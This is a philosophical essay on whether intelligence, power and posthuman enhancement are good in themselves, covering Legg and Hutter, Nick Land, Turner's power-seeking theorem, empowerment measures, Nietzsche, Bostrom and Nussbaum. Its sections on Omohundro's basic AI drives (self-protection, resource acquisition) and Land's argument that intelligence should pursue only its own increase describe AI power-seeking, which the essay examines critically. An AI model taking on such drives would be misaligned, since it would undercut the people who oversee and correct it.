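Legg and Hutter say their measure of intelligence is "in no way anthropocentric", and they may be right, since nothing in it refers to human beings. But it requires a view about which environments matter, much as judging an owl's hearing requires knowing what the owl needs to hear. That view need not be a human one, because it could reflect which environments are common in the universe that Dyson's dust clouds would share with people.

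### What a high score would be worth

None of this shows that intelligence is worthless. The ranking of two cooks may depend on whether the judges ask for curries or cakes, but both may still have a skill worth having. Even a perfect measure, though, would not show that intelligence is good for its own sake. An agent scores as highly for spreading a disease well as for curing it well if the rewards are the same. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) leaves the question of which futures are desirable outside his theory.

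The measure also ignores what happens inside an agent. Legg and Hutter require only that it perform well. A universe of agents with very high scores might therefore contain no experience. Hutter believes that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, but the definition neither includes nor supports that claim. If all value is tethered to someone for whom things can be good, as Korsgaard thinks, the value of such a universe may depend on whether Hutter is right.

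It is also unclear how to add intelligence up. No agent can score more than AIXI, so intelligence has a maximum on this scale. Hutter compares this to a world that contains only noughts and crosses, where nobody can be more intelligent than a player who always makes the best move. He points out that one could replace a score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), which grows without limit as *I* approaches 1. This new scale puts agents in the same order, but it can change what a maximiser should do. On the original scale, two minds that score 0.9 each have a total of 1.8, which is more than a single mind that scores 0.99. On the new scale, the two minds have a total of 20, while the single mind scores 100.

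Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a mind that scores 0.001 more than another seems only slightly more intelligent. He may be right, but a maximiser needs to know how much *better* it is to have the more intelligent mind, and we can't infer that from Hutter's remark.

A simpler reason to doubt that intelligence in this sense is an end in itself is that it is an ability, which people keep even in dreamless sleep. Aristotle noticed that a person could have every virtue and sleep through life, and he concluded that the human good must be an activity. If anything about intelligence is good for its own sake, it is more likely to be what intelligent beings do with it, such as understanding the world.

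### Counting grains of sand

Not all knowledge seems worth having. In "For the Love of Truth?" (2001), the philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines people at the beach who scoop up a handful of sand and count the grains. They learn a truth that nobody knew before, but Sosa finds it hard to see any value in knowing the number unless someone was already interested in it.

He does not conclude that truth is unimportant, since people who care about a question want the right answer. But on this view, a true belief adds value only if someone is interested in the question it answers.

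Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, also thinks that truths are easy to collect and that most of them are boring. Scientists want *significant* truths, and in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) he argues that significance depends on human interests, which include curiosity as well as practical needs. He compares science to map-making. The map of the London Underground distorts distances, which suits passengers but not someone who wants to walk. No ideal atlas could serve every purpose, and Kitcher thinks there is likewise no complete list of truths that matter regardless of what anyone cares about.

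Hutter says a program that produces one true statement after another, without ranking them by importance or using them, is "not too intelligent". He also observes that a library of all possible books would contain no information, because a reader would learn nothing from finding any particular book there. Both remarks support Midgley's complaint about storing information for no purpose.

If significance depends on interests, an engineer could easily produce significant knowledge by creating minds fascinated by sand, like the imagined creatures who adore gravel. Kitcher could reply that not every interest counts. When he discusses which research a society should pursue, he asks what people would choose after learning about one another's needs and deliberating together, and they probably would not choose to study sand. But that standard rests on what human beings would choose, so he would have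 to explain why it should apply to the minds fascinated by sand.

### Ranking knowledge by its form

Thomas Hurka offers a standard that doesn't rely on anyone's interests. In *Perfectionism* (1993), he argues that developing human nature is good in itself, whether or not people want or enjoy it, and that knowledge is part of this development. Knowledge is better in form if it is more general, covering more objects and times, and if it explains more of the other things the person knows.

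In a simplified scoring system, each known truth earns 1 point, plus 1 point for each further truth that it explains for the knower. A woman who has counted the grains in ten handfuls of sand knows ten unconnected truths and scores 10. A woman who knows a law of motion and nine facts that it explains also knows ten truths, but she scores 19, with 10 points for the law and 9 for the facts. Hurka can therefore say that the second woman's knowledge is better without asking which of them was more interested.

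Scoring knowledge by its generality and explanatory power gives a maximiser much of what she wants. Neither depends on having a human body, so physics worked out by an intelligent dust cloud could score as highly as Newton's. She also cannot reach a high score by counting the sand on every beach in the galaxy, because a long list of results would cover many grains but explain nothing.

Counting what a theory explains is harder than the illustration suggests, however. The law of gravity explains the fall of an apple, but that fall could count as a single fact or as a thousand facts about where the apple was at each moment. Two theories may rank differently under different ways of counting, just as two agents may rank differently under different reference machines. This is a less serious problem for Hurka, because knowledge of gravity will rank higher than knowledge of the grains in a handful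 of sand under any reasonable way of counting. It would matter more to someone trying to find the best use of a galaxy.

A mother's knowledge of what frightens her small son is specific and explains little else, yet she would be right to prefer it to a theorem in geometry. Hurka could say that it is valuable because it helps her comfort him and is part of loving him, so some of its value comes from other goods. That seems a fair reply, though it means that a universe with only the most general knowledge would lack some of the knowledge people value most.

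Hurka's way of measuring knowledge in *Perfectionism* could apply to any mind, but his reason for thinking that knowledge is good refers to human nature. Someone who accepts that reason cannot assume that knowledge would be good for creatures with a different nature. She could argue that they are rational too, or drop the appeal to nature and say that knowledge is just good. The second option gives the maximiser a good that keeps its value everywhere, but it gives up Hurka's explanation of why knowledge is good.

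### Contemplation and the gods

In the tenth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that the best activity is contemplation, by which he means thinking about truths one already understands. The first book looks for the human good in what human beings characteristically do, which might suggest that he thinks knowledge is good only as part of a human life. But he argues in the tenth that people can contemplate for longer than they can do anything else, that contemplation is the most pleasant of the activities that express virtue, and that a wise person can do it alone. He adds that it is sought for its own sake, because nothing comes of it except the contemplating.

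Aristotle says a life of contemplation would be too high for a human being, and that people can live it only because there is something divine in them. He rejects the advice that mortals should keep to mortal thoughts. He argues that the gods must be active, since nobody supposes they are asleep, but that it would be absurd to imagine them signing contracts, returning deposits or bravely facing danger. He concludes that their only activity is contemplation, and that the human activity most like it must be the happiest.

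Aristotle therefore describes a good that isn't specifically human and that he thinks exists in a purer form outside human life. This is a problem for anyone who cites him to show that intelligence has no value there. He adds that reason is what a human being most truly is, so he can claim that contemplation also suits human nature. He also says that a human thinker still needs food, health and other people, but he presents these needs as human limits, not as what makes contemplation worthwhile.

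The argument depends on the assumption that the gods live well. Someone who doubts this could describe their life as thinking for ever with nobody to love and nothing to do. It still differs from the life of thought without pleasure that Protarchus rejected, because Aristotle considers contemplation very pleasant. He also thinks it matters what the thinking is about. In the *Metaphysics* he says that some things are better not seen, and he gives the divine mind the best possible object, which is itself.

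Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out contemplation. They allow that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without a goal to apply its intelligence to, but they set this possibility aside because nobody could observe it and it would have no practical consequences. Aristotle values contemplation so highly partly because it has no practical consequences. A god who only thought would send no signals to its environment, so it would get the same score on their measure as an agent that does nothing.

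### Land's will to think

The British philosopher Nick Land goes further than Aristotle and thinks intelligence should have no purpose beyond increasing itself. Land is an influential writer on runaway technological change and a leading figure in neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement. His opponents accept what Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If they are right, an extremely intelligent machine might have making paperclips as its only final goal.

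In "Against Orthogonality", Land replies by appealing to what the computer scientist Steve Omohundro called basic AI drives. These include protecting oneself, using resources efficiently and acquiring more of them, all of which are useful for nearly any goal. Land thinks these drives are the only real purposes. In his view, nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating something useful as a means, and looking outside nature for any other purpose is hopeless. *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a blog essay, calls this last claim a "statement of faith" and doubts that Land could know it.

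Even if Land is right about where values come from, his conclusion doesn't follow. People may love their friends because cooperation helped their ancestors survive. By Land's account, friendship would then be a means that became an end, just like curiosity, so he would need another reason to choose intelligence over friendship.

Nick Land argues for valuing intelligence as an end in itself in "Will-to-Think". In a familiar thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he now opposes killing. Land imagines a different pill, which would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thinks that anyone who refuses this pill must trust something above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. Yet anyone who tries to work out whether to trust intelligence is already relying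 on it. He concludes that only those who side with thinking can think the question through without undermining themselves.

Gandhi has more choices than Land allows. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or spend some years studying ethics to find out which changes in his values would be improvements. Both would take a lot of thought. He can also trust intelligence as a guide without making greater intelligence his goal, just as a sailor in fog can trust her compass above everything else on board when her goal is to reach harbour.

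A more sympathetic reading of Land starts from the idea that people's present values give them little guidance about most of the universe. A rabbit has no view about how best to arrange distant stars, because it cannot think about them. Human concerns such as family and food help only a little more. Before people can want anything definite for a galaxy, they have to think about it, and this will probably change what they want. If so, intelligence cannot simply serve values that are already complete.

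This is a good reason to keep thinking and to be wary of fixing anyone's present values permanently. But it supports intelligence as a means of finding out what is worth wanting, which might include friendship or music. A defender of Bostrom can also agree that nearly every intelligent being will want to become more intelligent. The machine whose goal is to make paperclips would also try to become more intelligent, because it would then make more of them.

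The philosopher Reza Negarestani connects intelligence more closely with goodness. Urbanomic's *reengineering philosophy*, a publisher's piece on his work, reports his view that intelligence cannot be separated from its tendency to upgrade itself, which he interprets through Plato's idea of the Good. This fits the experience of studying, since people who begin to understand a subject often see how much better they could understand it. Still, an upgrade has to be an improvement by some standard. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as Legg and Hutter say, then a mind whose only goal is to be more intelligent resembles an athlete who trains only to become better at training. Such a mind is possible, and even admirable in a way, but it is hard to see why a universe should be full of such minds.

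Some of Land's defenders say that a universe of paperclips would be worthless because paperclips are dead, while a universe organised around intelligence would also grow in complexity and agency (the capacity to act on one's own purposes). Many people will find this view more attractive than Land's own, but it treats complexity and agency as goods in addition to intelligence, so intelligence is no longer the only end.

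Land expects minds that put intelligence first to win a contest against minds that hold it back to protect other values. This is less certain than he suggests, because a mind with other final goals can pursue intelligence just as hard as a means to them. Hutter also thinks competition would favour agents that want resources, and notes that bacteria survive and multiply very successfully without being very intelligent. Even if the minds that put intelligence first did win, that would not make their aims good, just as spreading successfully does not make a plague good.

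### What the Great Brains lacked

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) follows human history through eighteen species over two billion years. The third species values intelligence and creates the fourth, the Great Brains, to have as much of it as possible. Each is a brain that fills a building, with machinery to keep it alive. Its makers have left out most of the body and nearly all of the ordinary emotions, but it is intensely curious.

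The Great Brains make major progress in science, and eventually they dominate their makers and destroy most of them. But after a very long time their research comes to a standstill, and they begin to suspect that their design puts some things beyond them. They can study what other people value, as someone born deaf can study the physics of sound, but they cannot appreciate it because they lack the necessary bodies and feelings. They therefore design a fifth species with both powerful minds and healthy bodies, which replaces them.

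Stapledon's story is useful because the Great Brains fail by their own standard. They want to understand everything, but find that understanding what is valuable requires more than intellect. Land's Gandhi might face the same difficulty if the pill made him cleverer but removed the feelings through which he understood what mattered. The novel is not evidence about what such minds would be like, since Stapledon could have written the brains as contented for ever.

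The Great Brains also lacked bodies, feelings and a sense of what was worth knowing. The fifth species has all of these, and Stapledon presents its life as far richer than that of present human beings, though it is physically and mentally unlike them. The story therefore gives little support to the view that the Great Brains were missing humanity as it is now.

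## Power as an end in itself

The Great Brains also had the power to destroy most of their makers, but this did not help them find out what was worth doing. Power depends on a purpose even more obviously than intelligence does, because purpose is part of its best-known definition. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good".

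Hobbes's definition of power opens the chapter *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*. He counts strength, prudence and eloquence as natural powers. He calls riches, reputation and friends instrumental powers, because people gain them through their natural powers or by luck and then use them to gain more. He therefore thinks that power grows faster the more of it someone has, as a falling weight gains speed.

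People pursue power without limit, which is puzzling if power is a means by definition. Hobbes described a "perpetual and restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He explained that even people who would be content with moderate power cannot secure what they have without getting more. Suppose a shopkeeper wants only a quiet living and has saved enough to last a year. A richer rival across the road could undercut her for two years, so she saves more, and the rival does the same for the same reason. They cannot safely stop, though neither cares about power for its own sake. People's endless pursuit of power is therefore poor evidence that it has final value.

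There is a better case for valuing a power that nobody will use. John Locke imagined a man who wakes in a room with someone he has longed to see, and gladly stays to talk, not knowing that the door is locked. Many people feel that he lacks something worth having, even though he would never have tried the door. They may value the power to leave as insurance, in case of a fire for example. But even if that power is valuable as an end, this seems to be because the man has a life to direct. It is much harder to see value in an unlocked door in an empty building.

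### Power to do things and power over people

A woman who can swim across a river has the power *to* do something, while a judge who can send her to prison has power *over* her. The judge's power is also an ability, but it differs from the swimmer's in how one person's gain affects other people's power. If the swimmer teaches her neighbours to swim, they gain a power and she loses nothing.

In *The Elements of Law*, written before *Leviathan*, Hobbes said that power is simply the excess of one person's power over another's, because equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. *Thomas Hobbes* (Read, 1991) quotes this beside the definition from *Leviathan* and connects the zero-sum idea of power with a sovereign's power to command.

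Power can mean having more soldiers than a rival. If one lord has 70 soldiers and his only neighbour has 50, their advantages are +20 and −20, which sum to zero. Doubling both armies makes the advantages +40 and −40, and the total is still zero. So nobody could fill a universe with this kind of power, however many soldiers it held. MacIntyre probably had this kind in mind when he classed power as an external good. Anyone trying to maximise total power must instead mean the power to do things, and needs a way to measure it.

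### Counting the differences an agent can make

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called **empowerment**. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes their informal account of it as how much control or influence an agent has, and gives their formula:

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ)

- A₁, …, Aₙ is a sequence of *n* actions.
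- Oₙ is what the agent observes directly after them.
- I is mutual information, the number of bits that the observation reveals about which actions the agent took.
- "max" means the highest value over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its actions.

When every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about and notice. A robot that can move to any of four squares has 2 bits of empowerment. If it is stuck under a sofa, it has none. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains that the measure is zero when every action leads to the same next state. Empowerment is also zero if every command sends the robot to one of the four squares at random, because it measures how much the robot controls where it ends up, not just how many squares it can reach.

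People seem to care about control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) relates the empowerment measure to Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which suggests that people avoid situations where their actions have random effects or none, and that being stuck in such a situation can damage their mental health. This is some evidence that people value control in itself, though helplessness also keeps them from getting other things they want.

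The formula for empowerment contains no goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example that casts doubt on whether empowerment is a kind of power that can be measured without asking what it is for. In the example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it, and a robot can give her either of two sets of controls.

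The first set has seven switches that have nothing to do with any of her goals. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or leave them all alone, so she has eight choices per step and can produce 8³ = 512 histories. The second set lets her reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories. A robot maximising her empowerment would therefore give her the first set.

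| | Seven useless switches | Controls for her goals |
|---|---|---|
| Goals she can reach | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Empowerment if everything counts | log₂ 512 = 9 bits | log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment if only changes relevant to her goals count | 0 bits | 3.70 bits |

The last row reverses the order by changing what counts as an observation. Some versions of the measure allow this choice. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for instance, an agent may seek to control only the parts of its future state that a "sensor" selects.

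Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people achieve what they are trying to do. In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person can pursue either of two goals and reaches the one she chooses 90 per cent of the time. If someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing each goal produces the other, she never succeeds. Her actions still make as much difference as before, so her empowerment stays the same. A lift passenger would be in this position if the wires for the third and fifth floors were crossed, at least until she noticed.

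Empowerment can be defined mathematically without goals, but it can't measure something worth having without them. Someone has to decide which differences in outcome count and how many steps to look ahead. Counting every difference equally is also a decision, and a strange one, because it makes flipping a useless switch as important as curing a friend.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham that starts from a list of goals. The measure takes the probability that a person would reach each goal if she pursued it, raises each probability to a chosen exponent, and adds up the results. The final score is the logarithm of this sum, which doesn't affect the order. Suppose Ann is certain to reach one of four goals and cannot reach the others, while Beth has a 50% chance of reaching each. With an exponent of 1.5, Beth's sum is about 1.41 and Ann's is 1.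 With an exponent of 3, Beth's falls to 0.5 and Ann's is still 1. So even after people agree on the goals, they still have to decide how much breadth matters compared with reliability, which they do by choosing the exponent.

In practice, empowerment and goal-based measures of power often roughly agree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was somebody's possible goal, and found an average rank correlation of 0.58 between empowerment and a score based on reaching goals. Empowerment may therefore be a fair guide to useful power where few of the outcomes an agent can control are useless.

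### Averaging over possible goals

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, defines power in terms of goals. A situation's POWER (capitalized as a technical term) is roughly the best return an agent could get from there, averaged over a range of goals it might have. Each possible goal is a set of rewards for ending up in different states.

Suppose state A leads only to x, while from state B an agent can choose between y and z. The rewards of x, y and z are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The average reward from A is then 1/2. From B the agent takes the better of y and z. The chance that both are at most *r* is *r*², so the average of the better one is

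∫₀¹ (1 − *r*²) d*r* = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

B therefore has more POWER. A third option would raise its average to 3/4. In general, *n* options give an average of *n*/(*n* + 1), so each new option adds less than the last.

Suppose that the reward of x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, and nothing else changes. A is worth 0.9 and B is still worth 2/3, so A ranks first even though it offers no choice. B would need nine options to match A.

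Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open *tends* to increase POWER, and the example shows what "tends" means here. Any of the three states could have had the high range of rewards. If it is x, A scores higher. If it is y or z, B scores higher, by about 0.91 to 0.5, so the state with more options scores higher in two cases out of three. This is useful for predicting what an agent will do without knowing its goals. But anyone who wants to know which state is really worth more has to find out which case is the actual one, and treating the three as equally likely is another assumption about goals.

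A ranking by POWER therefore needs goals supplied from outside, just as a ranking by universal intelligence needs a view about which environments matter. The score is an average of other rewards, so an agent with a million options would have no POWER if every possible goal gave every state a reward of 0. A high POWER score therefore cannot show that power has final value, though this doesn't prove that it has none.

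### Nietzsche and the overcoming of resistance

The strongest case for power as a final good comes from Friedrich Nietzsche. In *The Antichrist* (written in 1888), he says that the good is whatever heightens the feeling of power, the will to power and power itself. He describes happiness as the feeling of growing in power and overcoming resistance.

The philosopher Bernard Reginster takes the remark about resistance to be the key to what Nietzsche means by the will to power. On his reading, it is a desire to overcome resistance in the course of pursuing something else. Suppose a woman sets out to row across the Atlantic:

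1. She wants to reach the other side.
2. The distance and the weather resist her.
3. She also wants to overcome resistance of this kind, so she wants there to be some.
4. When she lands, there is nothing left to overcome, and she needs a new project.

An airline could get the rower across the ocean in eight hours, but she would miss most of what she wanted from the crossing. After rowing it, she would soon start planning to row the Pacific. Her striving is endless for a different reason from that of the shopkeeper in Hobbes's kind of competition, who would happily stop if she felt safe.

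This reading also gives Nietzsche an answer to despair. Hussain (2012), in *Metaethics and Nihilism in Reginster's The Affirmation of Life*, explains that Reginster's Nietzsche is mainly concerned with the conviction that people cannot realise their highest values in this world. People form this conviction when they judge that suffering is bad and notice that life essentially involves it. But if overcoming resistance is good, some of the suffering that resistance causes is itself part of what makes a life good. Many people who have finished something very hard would say the same about their struggles.

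Power, on Reginster's view, is quite unlike the quantities in the formal measures. A being that could cross any ocean just by wishing would have more options than the rower and more control over where it ended up, but it would have nothing to overcome. A universe with the greatest possible empowerment could therefore dismay someone who followed Nietzsche on this reading.

If power is the overcoming of resistance, it cannot be the only thing anyone wants. Rowing for two months is only exercise unless the rower wants to reach the other side. A doctor who cared only about overcoming disease would have a reason to start epidemics. Reginster can reply that she would no longer be pursuing her patients' health, so she would not be overcoming resistance to that aim. This is a good reply, but it leaves the value of overcoming dependent on the value of the aim. A burglar who spends months learning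 to open a difficult safe may overcome as much as the rower does, but few people would think the world needs more of that kind of overcoming.

Other passages suggest a rival reading. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche says that life is essentially appropriation, injury and the overpowering of what is foreign and weaker. On this reading, the will to power is a first-order drive that aims directly at power and brings a person's other drives under its command. A composer, for example, may arrange her sleep, meals and company around her music. A person can seek power in this sense without pursuing a separate project, so it is a better candidate for an end in itself. But it includes power over others, which people find hardest to admire and which one person gains only at another's expense.

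According to Blackwell's synopsis of his book, Raymond Belliotti takes the will to power to be a second-order desire to have, pursue and attain first-order desires, not an instinct to oppress. He rejects the idea that it is merely a drive to attain and exert power. Nietzsche's texts give some support to both readings. As ethics, the second-order reading is much more attractive, because it explains why the rower's struggle seems admirable without implying that a conqueror's is too.

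Even if all living things want power, it does not follow that power is good. *The Affirmation of Life*, a review of Reginster's book of the same name, describes two ways Reginster thinks Nietzsche could justify calling power good. On the subjectivist view, a person's values are just her highest-ranking or most influential desires. Nietzsche can then recommend power to people who already rank it highly, but someone who ranks kindness higher has no reason to change her mind. On the fictionalist view, calling power good is part of a game of make-believe about values. Playing this game might change how people live, but it cannot show that a universe with more power in it would be better.

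### Potentia

Daniel Faggella, the founder of the research company Emerj, extends the idea to all life. He calls the growing total of life's capacities "potentia", a Latin word for power that Spinoza used for a thing's own power to act. Early microbes could move towards food. Their descendants came to see, fly and remember, and humans added languages and mathematics. Faggella hopes this growth will continue far beyond humanity. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition of a worthy successor to humanity, which would have more capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" suggests that he thinks moral value follows from the rest.

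The main attraction of potentia is that it covers far more than pleasure or intelligence. Frigerio defends a related idea in environmental philosophy, that every kind of power, not only thought, has a claim to value. But Frigerio wants this idea to guide how people treat the rest of nature, which seems to favour protecting the creatures that have the powers. Seeking to increase total potentia could instead favour replacing a forest with something more capable.

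The main objection is that a total of capacities includes bad ones and has no obvious unit. A virus that evolves to evade every vaccine has gained a capacity, and so has a torturer who learns a new technique. Suppose a forest has 100 kinds of capacity, each at strength 1, and a machine has 10 kinds, each at strength 20. The machine has the higher total if we add up strengths (200 to 100), but the forest does if we count kinds (100 to 10). The idea of capacity gives us no reason to prefer either method, and someone who picks one because it favours the creatures she admires is relying on another standard.

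A defender of potentia can reply that it was never meant to be a score. When there were only microbes, nobody could have listed friendship or music as goals. These became possible because life gained new capacities, including the capacity to feel. If people fix the goal now based on what they already value, they may prevent goods as far beyond them as music is beyond a microbe. This reply is more persuasive than Land's argument for intelligence because the growth it involves includes the feelings the Great Brains lacked.

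The reply gives a good reason not to settle the future too early. But the process that led to friendship and music also produced parasites and instruments of torture, and judging which of these were successes requires some standard besides growth. On this reply, new capacities are also valuable for what they lead to, which brings back Hobbes's definition of power as a means. Someone who hopes for goods nobody has yet imagined has reason to want some of life's capacities to grow and others, such as the virus's, to disappear.

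## Whether becoming posthuman could be good for a human being

Someone who wants some of life's capacities to grow could start with her own. She might want to stay healthy for 300 years, or to understand music too intricate for any human to follow. She would then have to ask whether the change would be good for her, which is a different question from how much good the universe contains.

### Bostrom's claim

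Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, calls a being **posthuman** if it has at least one central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He lists three central capacities: healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy and active; cognition, which includes the appreciation of music and humour as well as reasoning and memory; and emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people. An otherwise ordinary woman who was still fit at 500 would therefore be posthuman.

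Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive there is some way of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are. He sorts the possible objections into five levels and answers only the last two.

| Level | Objection | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It can't be done | Facts about what is possible |
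| 1 | It would be too difficult, risky or expensive | Facts about costs and side effects |
| 2 | It would be too bad for society | Facts about inequality, discrimination and conflict |
| 3 | Posthuman lives would be worse than human lives | The value of the two kinds of life |
| 4 | Posthuman lives might be good, but it would be bad for us to become posthuman or to create posthumans | What is good for beings like us |

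A person could accept both of Bostrom's claims and still oppose research into life extension, for instance because she expected only the rich to benefit.

### From small gains to large ones

Bostrom thinks most people already value the capacities in question. They fit air bags, pay for schools and drink coffee to stay alert. He doubts that people who say they don't want very long lives mean it. In one survey he cites, only 27 per cent of people wanted to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said it would be worth following a strict diet, exercising and avoiding stress to do so. The second question may simply have made people imagine a healthier old age. Very old people are best placed to judge whether life at 90 is worth having, and most of them want more of it. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 69 per cent would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent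 health.

None of this shows that anyone wants a *large* gain. To support that claim, Bostrom observes that gifted musicians seem at least as eager to improve as people with no ear for music, and he guesses that this would be true even in solitary confinement, where improving would bring no money or fame. If gains keep their value up to the top of the human range, it would be odd if they lost it just beyond. He admits that the evidence is anecdotal, and that the gifted may be gifted because they were keen to begin with.

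His reasoning makes it hard to believe that the benefits of greater abilities stop exactly at the present human level, but the losses may grow too. Suppose each step up in intelligence adds 10 to the value of a woman's life but also makes conversation with her husband and friends less rewarding. That loss is 1 at the first step and doubles at each later step. After four steps she has gained 40 − 15 = 25. A fifth step reduces this to 50 − 31 = 19, and a sixth leaves her worse off than when she started, at 60 − 63 = −3. After each of the first four steps, she could truthfully say that it had been worth taking.

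Bostrom can reply that a person's friends might become posthuman with her. He assumes throughout that posthumans would live among others like themselves, in a society suited to them. That is fair, since he claims only that becoming posthuman *could* be good, but it is less reassuring for the first person to try it, who might have no such society.

### Beyond the valley

*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) gives a more ambitious reason. It describes human life as "a minute subspace" of the ways of living that physics allows. Chimpanzees cannot understand philosophy or the subtleties of human friendship, and there may be goods that humans are equally unable to understand. Bostrom's 2008 paper compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon, and says that so much land must surely contain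 something valuable.

If posthumans could live every kind of life that humans can, and many others, then the best life open to them must be at least as good as the best one open to us, and the worst at least as bad. A larger range of lives is an advantage to someone who can choose well among them or turn back after a mistake. The villagers could turn back, and they had some basis for choosing because their sage had seen the lakes.

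Andrés Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), objects that "an unknown by definition cannot be a reason". He adds that Bostrom's picture of a space of possible lives gives no way to tell which changes would be improvements. Gills, wings and eyes that see radio waves would all take people outside the human region. The fact that memory is good does not mean that more memory is better. Even a real gain in capacity may not benefit anyone. Someone whose parents made him a mathematical genius might prefer to drink beer and watch soap operas, and a woman with exceptional empathy might use it to swindle pensioners.

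Vaccari is right that greater capacities do not guarantee a better life, but Bostrom says the same. He compares them to health and money, which usually improve a life but sometimes ruin it. Vaccari's argument is stronger against the view that humanity as a whole should aim for a posthuman future, since nobody can predict the combined result of countless separate choices. It is weaker against the claim that a few more centuries of health could be good for a particular person, who already knows what health is.

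Bostrom also tries to show that we can already value goods we don't know about. On Lewis's theory, our values are the things we would value if we were fully acquainted with them, so we may have some that we need better minds to discover. Vaccari repeats Nicholas Agar's example of posthumans with a superb sense of smell who come to treasure the scent of dog excrement. It would be absurd to say that we already value this scent. Bostrom could answer that a better nose would acquaint us with the smell, but we would love it only if our dispositions changed, and Lewis's theory relies on the dispositions we have now. That seems correct, but then Lewis's theory covers only the posthuman goods that people would want with roughly their present tastes.

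### What Odysseus turned down

Posthumans may not be able to live every kind of life that humans can. In "Transcending Humanity" (1990), Martha Nussbaum argues that some of the best human goods exist only within human limits. In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal and ageless if he will stay with her. He admits that his wife Penelope is less beautiful and will grow old, but he chooses to go home. Nussbaum thinks readers want him to go because a life without danger, ageing or loss would have no place for the courage and devotion they admire in him. Similarly, a race is worth winning because runners have bodies that tire, and winning would be no achievement for a god who could be anywhere instantly.

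Urquhart, in *Human Order*, likewise asks what sense it makes to call a god courageous. Nussbaum makes a subtler argument about love in her earlier book *The Fragility of Goodness*. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*, she writes that loving someone despite love's instability has a beauty that "a completely trustworthy love" would lack. She told the broadcaster Bill Moyers, in an interview excerpted by The Marginalian (2026), that being good requires an ability to trust uncertain things beyond one's control, even though they can shatter a person who has done nothing wrong.

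Odysseus's choice is weaker evidence than it looks, because he is refusing captivity and exile as well as immortality. Public Discourse (2020) points out that Calypso's island is far from any city and that he sleeps beside her against his will. If Calypso had offered to make his wife, his son and everyone else in Ithaca ageless too, and then to send him home, his refusal would be much harder to understand.

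The larger difficulty with this sort of objection is that Bostrom's posthumans are not gods. He replies that a posthuman "could be vulnerable, dependent, and limited". Suppose that people stopped ageing but that accidents and violence still killed 1 in 2,000 of them every year. About 61 per cent would live for another 1,000 years, and half would be dead after 1,386 years. They could still risk their lives for each other, and a husband could still leave. Runners who could cover 100 metres in five seconds could still race one another and would still get tired. Blackford (2004) says in *We Can Flourish as More than Human* that people will remain between the animals and the gods however much they enhance themselves.

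Nussbaum's argument is strongest against the wish to have no limits at all. She doesn't ask people to accept all their current limits, and she thinks it reasonable to keep struggling against hunger and disease. In "Transcending Humanity" she favours an internal, human kind of transcendence, in which people go beyond their ordinary limits without trying to leave human life behind. That leaves a lot of room for longer lives and better memories.

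### Three hundred years at the age of 42

Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that endless life would be unbearable. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir at 42 and stays that age for three centuries. Everything has become cold and boring to her, and she refuses to take the elixir again.

Williams did not think that death is good. People have what he called categorical desires, such as the desire to finish a book or see a child grow up, which give them a reason to stay alive and don't merely assume that they will. While someone has such desires, death is bad for her. But he thought that immortality could appeal to her only if the person who lives for ever is really her, and if that future life suits the aims she has now. This leads to a dilemma:

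- If her character stays much the same, then sooner or later everything that could mean something to a person of that character will have happened to her.
- If her character keeps changing, she may avoid boredom, but it is unclear why she should now care about the life of someone with such different aims.

In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) reports several replies to the first half. Nussbaum herself suggested in 2013 that Williams's fear of boredom might only reflect his own temperament. Richard Momeyer argued that the world is too varied for anyone to run out of new experiences, and that desires for food and sex renew themselves, so repetition needn't be dull. These replies are convincing for a life of a few thousand years, but less so for an eternal one. Some of Elina's troubles also came from being the only person who didn't age, rather than from the length of her life. She outlived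 everyone she knew and had to keep hiding who she was.

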